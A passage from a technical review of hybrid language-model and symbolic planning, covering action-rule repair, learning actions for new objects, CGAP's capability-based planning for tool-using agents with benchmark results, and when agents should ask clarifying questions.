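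GLM 5.2, an open-weight language model from June 2026, reached an F1 of 0.87 without access to the tests by inferring what each rule should be from the names of actions and predicates. But its repaired domains passed only 82% of the tests on average, and 6% in one domain. When the models were given the tests, the best pass rate rose to 92%, with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The language model therefore finds sensible repairs that may not fit the evidence. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher recommend combining it with the symbolic program, whose repairs fit the evidence but may make no sense, though they have not yet done so.

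The domains are public, so the models may have seen the correct versions in training. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher also left out a domain with deliberately misleading names, which would have made the task harder for the models because names are their main source of information.

### Learning rules by trying actions

Zhu, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *PSALM-V*, presented a system that learns its action rules by acting. A person supplies the name of each action, the kinds of object it applies to and the list of predicates. The system, which mostly uses GPT-4o, then works as follows:

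1. The agent explores to build a map, and the model turns the map into a problem file.
2. The model proposes a sequence of actions. A program checks the first five against the current rules and asks for replacements if any break them.
3. The agent carries out the sequence until an action fails.
4. The model decides whether a mistake in the problem file caused the failure. If so, it corrects the file and returns to step 2. Otherwise it writes its own error message, because the environment doesn't provide one.
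5. Using this message and what the agent observed, the model proposes preconditions and effects for every action, and a program updates its belief in each.
6. The program draws a domain file from these beliefs, and Fast Downward looks for a plan. If there is none, or the plan fails, the system returns to step 2.

A newly proposed condition normally starts with a belief of 1. If the model proposes the condition again, the belief changes from $b$ to $0.8b + 0.2$. It becomes $0.8b$ if the model leaves the condition out, and $0.8b - 0.14$ if the model proposes the opposite. For example, if the model first proposes that the microwave door must be open, and in the next round that it must not be, the belief in the first condition falls to 0.66. About two in three of the domain files drawn at that point would still include it. A wrong condition therefore loses influence gradually, and one bad round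 can't erase a well-supported condition.

In ALFRED, PSALM-V succeeded on 74% of tasks, compared with 60% for RoboGPT, the best earlier system. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which chose actions directly, succeeded on 37% and 31%. When Claude wrote the action rules in a single attempt, the rules were mostly right (an F1 of 0.76), but none of the resulting plans worked. This can happen when nearly every plan depends on one of the wrong rules.

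PSALM-V reached its 74% only after using 24 resets of the environment and 158 actions to learn the ALFRED rules. It also won every game in two simpler environments, but so did GPT-4o without a planner.

Zhu and colleagues also tested PSALM-V on three block-stacking tasks with a real robot arm. It recovered all the rules after about nine actions per task and met 67% of the goal conditions, compared with 17% for GPT-4o planning directly. The gap probably has little to do with the rules, because on one task GPT-4o's plan matched the reference plan and still met none of the goal conditions. Presumably the arm mishandled a block and GPT-4o had no chance to plan again.

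### Adding an action for an unfamiliar object

Sometimes the rules are complete until a new object arrives. Lu, Lorang and colleagues (2026), in *Novelty Adaptation Through Hybrid Large Language Model (LLM)-Symbolic Planning*, give the example of a simulated robot arm that can load a coffee pod from the table but has no action for taking one out of a drawer. Their system, developed at Tufts University, first writes the missing action and then learns to perform it:

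1. When the planner finds no plan, OpenAI's o3 reads the current state, the goal, the existing actions and a description of the new object. It proposes one new action that the robot could take immediately. The program asks five times and keeps the most common answer.
2. The program fills in the preconditions from the current state of the objects involved. The model writes the effects in order, such as grasping the drawer and then having it open.
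3. A symbolic search tests whether the task now has a plan. If it doesn't, the program works out which states the robot could reach next and asks the model for another action from there.
4. The robot carries out the plan until it reaches the new action. It learns this action by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error guided by a numerical reward. The smaller model o4-mini writes three candidate reward functions, and the program periodically drops the least successful one.

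Lu and colleagues compared the first three steps with a reinforcement-learning agent that explores until it happens to reach a state from which the planner can finish the task. They also compared the learned skills with those from two simpler reward schemes.

| New situation | Found the missing action: hybrid | Found it: exploration | Success of the learned skill | Best simpler reward scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
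| Lid on the pot | 10/10 | 10/10 | 99% | 58% |
| Nut on a round peg | 10/10 | 0/10 | 89% | 13% |
| Coffee pod in an open box | 10/10 | 0/10 | 100% | 14% |
| Coffee pod in a closed drawer | 7/10 | 0/10 | 99% (opening), 99% (taking) | 10%, 0% |

The drawer is the hardest case because two actions are missing. The hybrid took about 11 minutes to plan for it, compared with two minutes or less for the others. The exploring agent had no language model, so the large gap mainly shows how useful general knowledge about lids and drawers is. Lu and colleagues didn't test a pure language-model agent.

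The search in step 3 shows only that the new action would solve the task if it worked as written. A made-up action that moves the pod straight into the machine would also pass this search. Trying to learn the skill tests whether the action is possible, since a robot can't learn an action that is physically impossible.

The system also assumes that the robot already has the concepts it needs to handle a new object such as a drawer. The existing predicates must be enough to describe the new action, and the robot must recognise the drawer as a container and be able to tell whether it is open. In the experiments, the simulator supplied the true state directly.

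### Calling for repair only when planning fails

*DUPLEX* (Hua, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives the language model less to do. A small model, Qwen3-8B, reads the English description and fills in a form with the objects, their relations, the starting state and the goal. An ordinary script turns the form into a problem file, which rules out errors such as missing brackets. If Fast Downward can't find a plan, GPT-4o reads the planner's error report, works out what is wrong or missing, and edits the problem file until the planner succeeds.

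Hua and colleagues tested this on eight standard planning domains and four household ones:

| System | Standard domains | Household domains |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o planning directly | 11.9% | 27.2% |
| LLM+P with GPT-4o | 71.9% | 20.0% |
| DUPLEX without repair | 83.8% | 50.9% |
| DUPLEX | 97.5% | 83.5% |

Even without repair, an 8-billion-parameter model filling in a form did better than GPT-4o writing PDDL. Repair helped most in domains where the first file tended to leave out facts. In Floortile, the floor-painting domain that LLM+P failed completely in 2023, repair raised the success rate from 30% to 85%.

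The baselines had no similar chance to recover. LLM+P received no error reports, and the direct planner wrote its whole plan at once, unlike a ReAct agent. So the results support form-filling and repair, but they don't show that DUPLEX would beat a pure language-model agent that receives feedback.

A person writes the domain file for DUPLEX, and the system never changes it. In the microwave example, DUPLEX would fail with either gap. If the rule for `heat` lacks the condition about the door, the planner still returns a plan, so nothing triggers a repair. If the rule for `close` is missing, GPT-4o is called to make a repair but can edit only the problem file. It could make the planner succeed by falsely stating that the mug is already inside the shut microwave. Hua and colleagues count a task as solved when a validator confirms the plan, but they don't specify whether the validator uses the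 original problem file or the repaired one. If it uses the repaired one, a plan based on an invented fact would pass.

### Rules that are too strict

Systems can also learn rules from records of past actions, even when those records are incomplete. *Neurosymbolic Action Model Learning under Partial Observability* (Kikaj, De Smet and colleagues, 2026) presents NeSyAM, which learns from sequences of images, the actions taken, and a full description of the final state. It looks for rules that fit the whole sequence. If the robot's gripper is out of view just after it picks up a block, later images or the final state may still show that it was holding the block.

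Across six domains, the correct rules contained 90 relevant links between an action and a predicate. For example, a block must be clear before it can be picked up. When Kikaj and colleagues hid parts of the images, NeSyAM still recovered 88 or 89 of these links on average, depending on which parts they hid. ROSAME-I, an earlier method that compares neighbouring images, recovered 61 or 68.

However, NeSyAM also included about 65 to 77 of the 101 possible links that the correct rules do not contain. Records of successful actions show what was true when an action worked, but not which of those conditions were necessary. If the kitchen light was on every time someone used the microwave, someone would have to try it in the dark to find out whether `heat` requires light.

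A planner that obeys an overly strict rule will never try this. NeSyC, the rule-learning system that mostly waited in Lee and colleagues' survival game, got stuck in this way. It revises its rules during a game only when the environment rejects one of its actions, and waiting is never rejected. It also failed all 104 factory repair tasks, and in the 64 small and medium ones it did nothing but wait for 3,000 turns. Lee and colleagues tested their own reconstruction of NeSyC, so the original system might do better. An extra precondition can therefore prevent the agent from learning anything, unlike a missing one, which causes a failure the agent can learn from.

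### The same records, with and without explicit rules

OntoAct, Lee and colleagues' own system, turns past records into rules about types of objects. For example, a machine can stop when the storage unit that feeds it is empty and nothing is arriving to refill it. The language model uses these rules to explain the current fault, and a failed repair counts as evidence against its explanation.

The factory tests compare ReAct with and without maintenance records. They also include IfR, a pure language-model agent that turns the records into general rules in plain English.

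| Agent | Small factories | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 39% | 53% | 45% |
| ReAct with records | 39% | 53% | 40% |
| IfR | 64% | 67% | 65% |
| OntoAct | 79% | 83% | 90% |

Access to the records did not help ReAct overall. However, ReAct received at most five records, chosen at the start of each task, while OntoAct and IfR processed all of them in advance, so the comparison does not quite isolate the effect of the form the information took. Large factories had at least 60 records each. Some faults could be traced only by combining several records, such as one showing that machine A supplies B and another showing that B supplies C. On these faults in large factories, OntoAct fixed 14 of 17, while IfR and ReAct with records each fixed 4.

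IfR's lead over ReAct suggests that much of the benefit comes from working out general rules beforehand, which doesn't require a symbolic program. But OntoAct's advantage did not shrink with a stronger model. With GPT-5.6 Terra, OntoAct fixed every fault in the medium factories, while IfR stayed at 67% and ReAct with records reached 56%. OntoAct has no symbolic planner, so its results support explicit rules and checks, not planning by search. People also wrote the types, relations and rule forms it can use.

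The survival game, called Mars, is a better test of unfamiliar rules. Records raised ReAct's average score across the game's seven altered worlds from 8.0% to 10.6%, and OntoAct scored 15.9%. When the terrain, survival rules and task requirements all changed at once, every agent scored below 2%.

### When repair works

Repair clearly helps hybrids in these tests, but it depends on detecting the error, and some errors never cause an action to fail. Suppose the rule for `heat` wrongly lists `(clean ?i)` among its effects, and the user wants a clean, hot mug. The planner leaves out the washing, every action succeeds, and the robot delivers a dirty mug. A simulator would report that the agent hadn't reached the goal, but in a home somebody would have to look at the mug to discover the mistake.

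The system also needs a good explanation of what went wrong. When Zhu and colleagues removed the error messages that PSALM-V writes for itself, the F1 score of its rules for ALFRED fell from 0.91 to 0.64. The model can write useful messages because its training text covers ovens and fridges well, so the method should work less well for unusual equipment.

Identifying which file contains the error is just as important, because a system that mistakes a wrong fact for a wrong rule damages a correct rule. In a smaller test, Zhu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Qwen 2.5 72B in only one part of PSALM-V, the part that checks the problem file for mistakes. The F1 fell from 0.83 to 0.34, the largest drop from changing the model in any single part.

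Finally, learning by trial and error requires that mistakes do little harm. The Tufts robot trains for hundreds of thousands of simulated steps per skill, and a wrong repair in Lee and colleagues' factories only wastes time. But if the missing precondition is that the mug isn't made of metal, a robot may damage the microwave before it learns the rule. In such cases, a person or a language model has to supply the rule in advance.

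A ReAct agent avoids some of these problems because it can shut the microwave and continue without deciding which precondition was missing. An overly strict rule also can't block its actions, which is probably why ReAct scored higher than NeSyC in Mars. But what it learns stays in its context, and in Mars the agents could see only their last ten turns. A hybrid that corrects its rule for `heat` applies the correction to every later plan, even if the correction is wrong.

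Saving lessons as text makes them last longer, but the agent may not follow them. Lee and colleagues examined crafting and building actions in Mars for which IfR and OntoAct had both learned the correct material requirements. IfR broke these requirements in 20 of 107 actions, usually because it was following an earlier plan without rechecking it. OntoAct's model proposed 70 actions that broke them, and the program stopped all 70. But where OntoAct had no explicit rule about materials, 363 of its 622 crafting and building actions lacked the required materials.

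## Missing inputs in tool-using agents

A kitchen robot may lack a fact about the kitchen or a rule for acting in it. A software agent that books hotels or sends messages more often lacks an argument, which is a value that a tool needs before it can run. *ComplexFuncBench* (Zhong, Du and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a travel website. To search for hotels with a pool, the agent has to pass the code `facility::433`, which it can learn only by calling another tool first. Other arguments have to come from the user. If someone asks an agent to buy shares without naming the company, no tool can supply the name.

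Missing arguments are awkward to represent in PDDL, because a problem file has to list its objects in advance and nobody can list every code, price and address that a tool might return. *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (Shrestha, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) describes CGAP, a system that avoids this problem by planning based on whether a value is available, not what the value is.

### From a tool catalog to action rules

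Suppose a user asks for the weather in Paris and Nice next Monday, and in Nice on Tuesday. The agent has three tools. One finds a city's coordinates, one turns a phrase like "next Monday" into a date, and one fetches a forecast.

A tool-using agent normally receives a catalog with each tool's name, an English description and a list of inputs. In CGAP, an ordinary program turns this catalog into PDDL, with required inputs as preconditions and outputs as effects. Two of the resulting rules could look like this:

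```
(:action lookup-city
  :precondition (available city)
  :effect (and (available lat) (available lon)))

(:action forecast-1
  :precondition (and (available lat) (available lon)
                     (available date))
  :effect (and (available weather) (success forecast-1)))
```

The rules have no variables for cities or dates. The fact `(available lat)` means the agent has a latitude, from the user or a tool, but doesn't identify the place. The planner therefore never has to predict what value a tool will return.

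Catalogs always name a tool's inputs but often leave out its outputs. When the outputs are missing, CGAP infers them from naming conventions, such as a tool name that starts with `get` or `lookup`, and from documentation that identifies the tool supplying a given input. Output and input names must match exactly unless someone has listed them as equivalent. Without that listing, the planner can't connect a tool that returns `lat` to one that requires `latitude`.

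A language model extracts from the request the results the user wants, but not the steps needed to get them. Each result becomes a separate goal. The weather request has three goals, so the program makes three copies of the forecast rule, each with its own `success` marker. If the goal were just `(available weather)`, the first forecast would satisfy it and the planner would stop.

### Five planned actions, seven calls

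CGAP searches breadth-first, so it considers every shorter plan before any longer one. For the weather request, it finds a five-action plan with one city lookup, one date conversion and three forecasts.

Five calls aren't enough, because the request involves two cities and two dates. The planner includes only one lookup because `(available lat)` stays true after the first. A language model adds the missing calls during execution. At each step it can carry out the next action in the plan, insert up to four supporting actions, or stop and ask the user. The calls are then:

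1. Look up Paris.
2. Convert "next Monday" to a date.
3. Get the forecast for Paris on Monday.
4. Look up Nice (inserted).
5. Get the forecast for Nice on Monday.
6. Convert "Tuesday" to a date (inserted).
7. Get the forecast for Nice on Tuesday.

The program accepts an insertion only if the longer plan is still valid from the current state. The model can't remove or reorder the three forecasts. But the program can't check whether an inserted call is useful, so it would accept a second lookup of Paris just as it would accept the lookup of Nice.

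If the user follows up with "Use Wednesday instead of Tuesday", CGAP cancels the Tuesday goal, adds a new one and makes only two more calls. It already has the coordinates of Nice, and it keeps the Monday results.

### A source for every argument

Language models sometimes invent a value when they lack one that a tool call needs. In *ToolSandbox*, Lu, Holleis and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 a task that required the current time but removed the tool for reading the clock. GPT-4 made up a timestamp and used it in a calculation.

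In CGAP, the model cites a source for each argument instead of writing the value itself. The source is either a passage in the conversation or a field in a successful tool response. A program then copies the value or converts it in a fixed way, such as turning the text "2" into a number. The only exceptions are default values set by the application's developers. The program also checks that the action's preconditions hold, that the argument has the right type and that the application allows the call.

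After the call, the program checks that the tool reported success. If the call should deliver a result the user requested, a language model then compares the result with the request. If the model rejects the result, the goal stays open and CGAP plans again.

These rules would have blocked GPT-4's timestamp, which had no source, but they don't block a real value used in the wrong place. The model could cite the coordinates of Paris for the Nice forecast and pass every check before the call. The check after the call should catch the mistake, which here wastes one call. If the tool cancels an order, though, a check after the call is too late to prevent the cancellation.

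### Results on four benchmarks

Shrestha and colleagues tested CGAP on four sets of tasks, which involve different kinds of missing information:

- ToolSandbox simulates a phone assistant. Some tools depend on settings that the user doesn't mention. Sending a message fails if cellular service is off, and the agent can't switch the service on while the phone is in low-battery mode. The test used 120 of the 1,032 scenarios.
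- ComplexFuncBench has travel requests that need about five calls on average, many with arguments from earlier responses. The test used 250 of the 1,000 requests. Its annotators deleted responses that left more than one reasonable choice, so values may be missing but are not ambiguous.
- The multi-turn part of BFCL, the benchmark that Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) present in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, simulates services such as a file system and a trading account. Some conversations leave out a value or a function. The test used 200 of the 800 conversations.
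- The retail tasks in τ²-Bench, from Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, have a simulated customer who wants to cancel, change, return or exchange orders under a written policy. The test used all 114.

The main baseline is a plain agent that receives the same catalog and calls tools in a loop until it replies. Every agent ran each task three times.

| Model and agent | ToolSandbox | ComplexFuncBench, tasks | ComplexFuncBench, correct calls | BFCL | τ²-Bench retail |
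|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, plain | 52.3 | 47.6 | 66.0 | 34.0 | 47.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b, CGAP | 81.2 | 58.0 | 74.9 | 52.0 | 61.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, plain | 58.6 | 53.2 | 72.2 | 48.0 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, CGAP | 83.1 | 64.0 | 81.3 | 62.0 | 44.7 |
| GPT-5 mini, plain | 72.4 | 60.8 | 81.9 | 56.5 | 64.9 |
| GPT-5 mini, CGAP | 86.3 | 66.0 | 87.0 | 62.5 | 73.7 |

ToolSandbox scores measure how closely a conversation matches a set of required events. The other columns are percentages.

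CGAP scored higher in all 15 comparisons. The largest gain was 28.9 points, on ToolSandbox with gpt-oss-20b, and the gains with GPT-5 mini were between 5 and 14 points. Shrestha and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by bootstrapping, redrawing the tasks at random 10,000 times and recalculating the difference each time. All 15 of the 95% intervals exclude zero, but some come close to it. For example, the interval for the 8.8-point gain on the retail tasks with GPT-5 mini is 0.9 to 16.7.

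The scoring may enlarge some of these gains. For the retail tasks, BFCL and the ComplexFuncBench task score, an agent gets credit for a task if it succeeds in at least two of three runs. If it succeeds with probability $p$ each time, independently, it gets credit with probability

$$3p^2 - 2p^3.$$

An agent with $p = 0.4$ on every task would score 35%, and one with $p = 0.6$ would score 65%, so a true gap of 20 points would be measured as 30. On tasks that an agent nearly always solves or nearly always fails, the measured gap would be smaller than the true one. ToolSandbox scores are averages over the three runs, so this inflation can't explain the largest gain.

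CGAP also does more checking than the plain agent, which might explain its lead. To test this, Shrestha and colleagues gave the plain agent with gpt-oss-20b enough extra rounds of self-checking to use about as many tokens as CGAP. The plain agent's scores rose by only 3 to 5 points on the four benchmarks.

Two other baselines have the language model plan in advance. ReWOO writes out its steps with placeholders, such as `#E1`, for results it doesn't have yet. LLMCompiler writes a graph of which calls depend on which, and a scheduler runs each call once its inputs are ready. With gpt-oss-20b, ReWOO stayed within 3 points of the plain agent on every benchmark. LLMCompiler was slightly better than the plain agent on ToolSandbox and 7 to 17 points worse elsewhere, partly because the model wrote invalid plans and incorrect arguments. Shrestha and colleagues adapted both systems for these benchmarks,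 and a different adaptation of LLMCompiler might do better. They didn't test a language model trained specifically to plan, like the one in *Beyond ReAct* (Wei, Dong and colleagues, 2025).

### When a value or function is missing

The category scores are more relevant to incomplete information, but they are available only for gpt-oss-20b. The middle column shows CGAP with a language model writing the plan and everything else unchanged.

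| Category | Plain agent | CGAP, language model plans | CGAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL, nothing missing | 44 | 48 | 54 |
| BFCL, missing function | 36 | 44 | 52 |
| BFCL, missing parameter | 24 | 34 | 46 |
| BFCL, long distracting text | 32 | 42 | 56 |
| ToolSandbox, missing tool | 34.2 | 55.8 | 63.6 |

In the missing-parameter conversations, the user at first leaves out a value that a function needs. CGAP completed 46% of these and the plain agent 24%, which were drops of 8 and 20 points from the conversations where nothing was missing. When a function was missing, the drops were 2 and 8 points, respectively.

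Each BFCL category has only 50 conversations, so the 95% intervals extend roughly 12 to 14 points either side of each score. CGAP's largest gain in BFCL, 24 points, was in the category with long distracting text, where no information is missing. So CGAP seems to handle difficult conversations better in general, not just those with missing values.

The BFCL scores also can't show that CGAP is better at noticing a missing value. *Asking Earns Nothing* (Liu and Han, 2026) explains that the scorer skips the turn where the information is missing, so an agent gets no credit for asking and is penalized for guessing only if the guess causes problems in a later turn. The next user message supplies the missing value whether or not the agent asked for it. When Liu and Han told gpt-5.4 to act without asking, its score in the missing-parameter category rose from 31.5% to 45.0%. CGAP's 22-point gain could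 therefore come largely from completing the rest of the conversation.

The scorer may favor CGAP in another way. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) point out in *CAREFUL-Bench* that BFCL doesn't penalise extra calls that leave the final state unchanged, so any unnecessary lookups CGAP inserted would not lower its score. Scoring errors also add noise. Liu and Han report that *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Bhat, Vaghasiya and colleagues, 2026) compared the verdicts of four tool-calling benchmarks, including BFCL and τ²-Bench, with human judgments and found disagreement in 18.5% of cases.

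ToolSandbox provides better evidence. In its "insufficient information" scenarios, a necessary tool is missing, and the score falls to zero if the agent makes a call that would require an invented input. CGAP scored 63.6 and the plain agent 34.2. An agent can do well in these scenarios by hardly ever calling a tool. In 2024, Lu and colleagues found that a small Mistral model scored 76.8 on them while failing most other tasks. Avoiding tool calls doesn't explain CGAP's score, because CGAP also improved in the categories that reward action.

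Most of this gain remained when a language model wrote the plan. The planner accounts for about 8 of the 29 points, and the other 21 or so come from the rest of CGAP, which includes the source rule and the step that splits a request into goals. These scores don't show whether agents generally ask for a missing input when they should.

### What the planner adds

Search is only one of many differences between CGAP and a plain agent. Shrestha and colleagues tested two replacements for the planner. In the first, the language model receives the same goals, state and action rules and writes the list of actions. The program checks the list and allows one repair. In the second, a simple program works backward from each goal through a graph of dependencies. It puts each action after the ones that supply its inputs but ignores anything an action undoes.

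Shrestha and colleagues also tested whether the extra information CGAP received, rather than its planning, could explain the results. On ToolSandbox, CGAP had hand-written rules about how phone settings depend on one another, and the plain agent didn't. The researchers turned each rule into an English sentence, such as "Looking up holidays requires Wi-Fi", and added the sentences to the plain agent's prompt.

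| Agent with gpt-oss-20b | ToolSandbox, phone settings | ToolSandbox, all | ComplexFuncBench, tasks | BFCL | τ²-Bench retail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 62.8 | 52.3 | 47.6 | 34.0 | 47.4 |
| Plain with rules as notes | 79.6 | 58.4 | – | – | – |
| CGAP, language model plans | 70.7 | 64.4 | 53.6 | 42.0 | 53.5 |
| CGAP, dependency graph | 89.5 | 78.1 | 57.6 | 52.5 | 59.6 |
| CGAP, search | 98.4 | 81.2 | 58.0 | 52.0 | 61.4 |

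On tasks that depend on phone settings, the notes raised the plain agent's score from 62.8 to 79.6, closing almost half of the gap with CGAP. CGAP still scored nearly 19 points higher with the same information, so the form in which an agent uses its rules also matters.

On the phone-settings tasks, the plain agent with notes scored higher than CGAP with a language model as planner, although both used the same model and the same rules. The difference could be due to chance, since the intervals overlap. But gpt-oss-20b could plausibly be better at following a few English sentences one step at a time than at arranging formal actions in advance.

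The dependency graph did about as well as search on ComplexFuncBench, BFCL and the retail tasks. In CGAP's models of those benchmarks, no action undoes another, so working out which call supplies which input is enough. On the phone-settings tasks, search scored 8.9 points higher. Suppose a user wants to text a friend and turn off cellular service. The dependency graph doesn't require the text to be sent first, so a planner that ignores what actions undo may turn off the service and leave the text unsent. A search that tracks such effects puts the text first.

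The advantage of search over a language-model planner depends heavily on the model:

| Points gained by search | ToolSandbox | ComplexFuncBench, tasks | ComplexFuncBench, correct calls | BFCL | τ²-Bench retail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 16.8 | 4.4 | 4.5 | 10.0 | 7.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 11.8 | 5.6 | 5.3 | 7.0 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 4.8 | 3.2 | −0.1 | 2.0 | 3.5 |

With GPT-5 mini, only the gain on ToolSandbox is clearly above zero. ToolSandbox is the only one of the four benchmarks where CGAP's rules let one action undo another, which is probably why search still helps there. This explanation is untested for GPT-5 mini, the strongest model, because there is no separate phone-settings score for it and the dependency graph was run only with gpt-oss-20b.

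Invalid plans explain part of the shrinkage. With gpt-oss-20b, 23% of turns ended because the language model's plan was still invalid after its one repair, compared with 19% with Qwen3-32B and 4% with GPT-5 mini. More repairs would presumably have narrowed the gap for the weaker models. Even on tasks where the language model never ended with an invalid plan, however, search still led by 9.8 points. Some valid plans changed settings unnecessarily or made changes in a poor order.

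Models stronger than GPT-5 mini, which dates from 2025, may need search even less but may still benefit from the rest of CGAP. With GPT-5 mini writing the plans, CGAP beat the plain agent by about 9 points on ToolSandbox and by 2 to 5 points on the other measures.

### What "no plan" certifies

CGAP's search can end without a plan in two ways. If it has examined every state it can reach and none satisfies the goals, it returns "no plan", which proves that no sequence of calls that obeys CGAP's rules can complete the request from the current state. If it has examined 2,048 states without finishing, it returns "limit", and a plan may still exist.

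The limit is fairly low. A request for twelve unrelated results has $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ combinations of finished and unfinished results, so breadth-first search would hit the limit even though any order would work. With gpt-oss-20b, 11% of turns ended in "no plan" or "limit", but Shrestha and colleagues didn't measure the two separately, so it is unclear how often users would get the proof.

The proof applies only to the catalog as CGAP compiled it. If a tool returns coordinates but neither its name nor its documentation indicates this, CGAP has no rule for obtaining coordinates and may report "no plan" for a request that the tools could fulfil. A mismatch between `lat` and `latitude` can have the same result.

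"No plan" can also mean that the user needs to supply a missing input. If someone asks for Monday's weather without naming a city, no fact makes `(available city)` true and no tool produces a city, so the search fails at once. Asking the user for the city would fix this, and CGAP's language model could ask in the reply it writes after a failed search.

But the planner detects a missing input only when no value of that type is available. Suppose the user asks for Monday's weather in Paris and Tuesday's weather "where my sister lives", without saying where she lives. Paris makes `(available city)` true, so the planner returns a complete plan. The language model then has to recognize that it has no source for the sister's city and ask the user. The source rule prevents it from making up a city, but not from using Paris for both days.

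Finding a valid plan guarantees even less than finding none. It shows that the inputs could become available in the right order, but a tool may still fail or return nothing useful. On the retail tasks, for example, CGAP has no rule that only pending orders can be cancelled, so the planner may include a cancellation that the tool then rejects, just as it would reject one from the plain agent.

### Costs and errors the checks miss

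With gpt-oss-20b, CGAP used 1.3 to 1.6 times as many tokens per task as the plain agent. On ToolSandbox, CGAP averaged 97,600 tokens and the plain agent averaged 61,700. The extra tokens come from the language-model calls that interpret the request, choose sources and check results. The search itself uses no tokens, and replacing it with a language model slightly increased CGAP's token use on ToolSandbox and BFCL. LLMCompiler used more tokens than CGAP, and ReWOO used fewer than the plain agent. Shrestha and colleagues didn't measure how long users would have to wait.

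CGAP also needs some manual preparation. Someone had to write the rules about phone settings and name the outputs of some ToolSandbox tools. For ComplexFuncBench, CGAP had fixed programs for converting dates and times. The other two benchmarks needed no such preparation, and CGAP still improved on the plain agent there, so hand-written rules can't account for all of its gains. They probably matter most for tools with side effects that a list of inputs and outputs doesn't show.

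Removing the source rule lowered the four benchmark scores by 3.6 to 5.4 points, and removing the language-model check after each requested result lowered them by 1.6 to 2.7. The language-model check may have a smaller effect because few wrong results reach it or because it misses many of them. Shrestha and colleagues haven't counted how often the check accepts a wrong result, how often the model cites the wrong source, or how often it misreads the original request. If the model misses one of three requested forecasts when it reads the request, CGAP can complete the other two correctly and treat the request as finished. The model also writes the final reply freely, so it can misreport a forecast that CGAP retrieved correctly.

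## Recognising that information is missing: asking, declining and stopping

When CGAP's source rule stops a language model from inventing a value for a tool call, the agent has four options. It can find out by acting, as when the kitchen robot opens cabinets until it sees the mug. It can ask the user, which may be the only way to learn which of two cabinets the user means. It can assume an answer and say so, for example by putting the mug in the left cabinet and telling the user where it is. Or it can decline, which is right if the house has no mug. A silent guess is as likely to be wrong as an announced one, but the user discovers the mistake later.

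### When a question is worth asking

Suppose the user says "put the mug in the cabinet", and the robot estimates a 70% chance that this means the left one. If the robot guesses wrong, the user spends two minutes looking for the mug, so guessing wastes 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 minutes of the user's time on average. If a question would take a minute of the user's attention, the robot shouldn't ask. It should use the left cabinet and mention that it did.

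Now suppose the instruction is to throw out the box by the door, and there are two boxes there. The robot is again 70% sure which one the user means, but replacing the contents of the wrong box would take an hour. Guessing now costs 0.3 × 60 = 18 minutes on average, so the robot should ask. If the answer would settle the matter, an agent should ask when

$$(1-p)\,L > c,$$

where $p$ is the probability that its best guess is right, $L$ is the loss from a wrong guess and $c$ is the cost of the question. A question that only raises the robot's chance of picking the right box from 70% to 78% saves 0.08 × 60 = 4.8 minutes. A question whose answer wouldn't change the robot's choice saves nothing.

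The same comparison applies to the other options. Reading the labels on the boxes may take less time than asking a question. Announcing a guess reduces $L$ if the user can still correct the mistake, which is possible with the mug but not with a box that a rubbish truck has taken away. If nobody is home to answer, and leaving both boxes until tomorrow would take up five minutes of the user's time, the robot should leave them and explain why, since five minutes is less than 18.

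Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turned this rule into a procedure. The language model estimates how likely each possible user intention is, simulates answers to several candidate questions, and calculates how much each question would improve its final choice. It asks the best question if the improvement exceeds the penalty for asking, and otherwise acts. With GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, this did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The alternatives included confidence thresholds, which make an agent ask whenever its confidence falls below a set level. A threshold treats the mug and the box alike, because the robot is 70% sure of both. In a guessing game that mixed animals worth 1 point with medical diagnoses worth 10, the procedure scored 14.14 and the best threshold 11.49. However, Dong and colleagues supplied the point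 values and the penalty for asking, both of which a household robot would have to estimate.

A single confidence score also doesn't show whether an agent is unsure because the next step is hard or because the request is unclear. Only an unclear request calls for a question. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, had ReAct-style agents report uncertainty about the next step and about the request separately, and ask when uncertainty about the request passed a threshold. In a version of ALFWorld where half the tasks lacked important details, the F1 score for asking on the right tasks was 73% higher than with a single confidence score, averaged over five models.

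Asking more questions doesn't necessarily help an agent complete more tasks. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) paired a customer-service agent with a small model that could ask the user questions. Without the small model, the agent completed 15.4% of tasks. Before training, the small model asked 4.2 questions per task, and the agent completed 14.9%. They then rewarded the small model for questions whose answers made the user's real goal easier to predict. After this training, it asked only 1.3 questions per task, and the agent completed 17.8%. When the reward came from a judge of question quality instead, the agent completed 13.2%. These differences are small for a test of 165 tasks, but they are consistent with the rule that a question is useful only to the extent that its answer changes something.

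### How often agents ask

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether pure language-model agents ask when they need to. They had a language model mark pieces of an instruction that could be deleted and score how essential and how guessable each one was. They then deleted one or two pieces to create each variant and ran agents on it several times. They labelled a variant "outcome-critical" if the agents always failed, "divergent" if the results varied, and "benign" if the agents reliably worked out what was missing. They discarded variants that had turned into a different valid task, as when a request for users aged 18 to 34 becomes a request for all users.

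This produced 285 variants of office, coding and tool-use tasks. Agents attempted them with and without a tool for questioning a simulated user, who answered only questions about the deleted pieces. The table gives the share of tasks that each model solved at least once in three attempts:

| Model | Tool use: runs with a question | Tool use: solved without → with the user | Coding: runs with a question | Coding: solved without → with the user |
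|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42% → 74% | 81% | 69% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 47% → 78% | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39% → 71% | 11% | 79% → 79% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 46% → 72% | 12% | 69% → 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44% → 65% | 0% | 73% → 72% |

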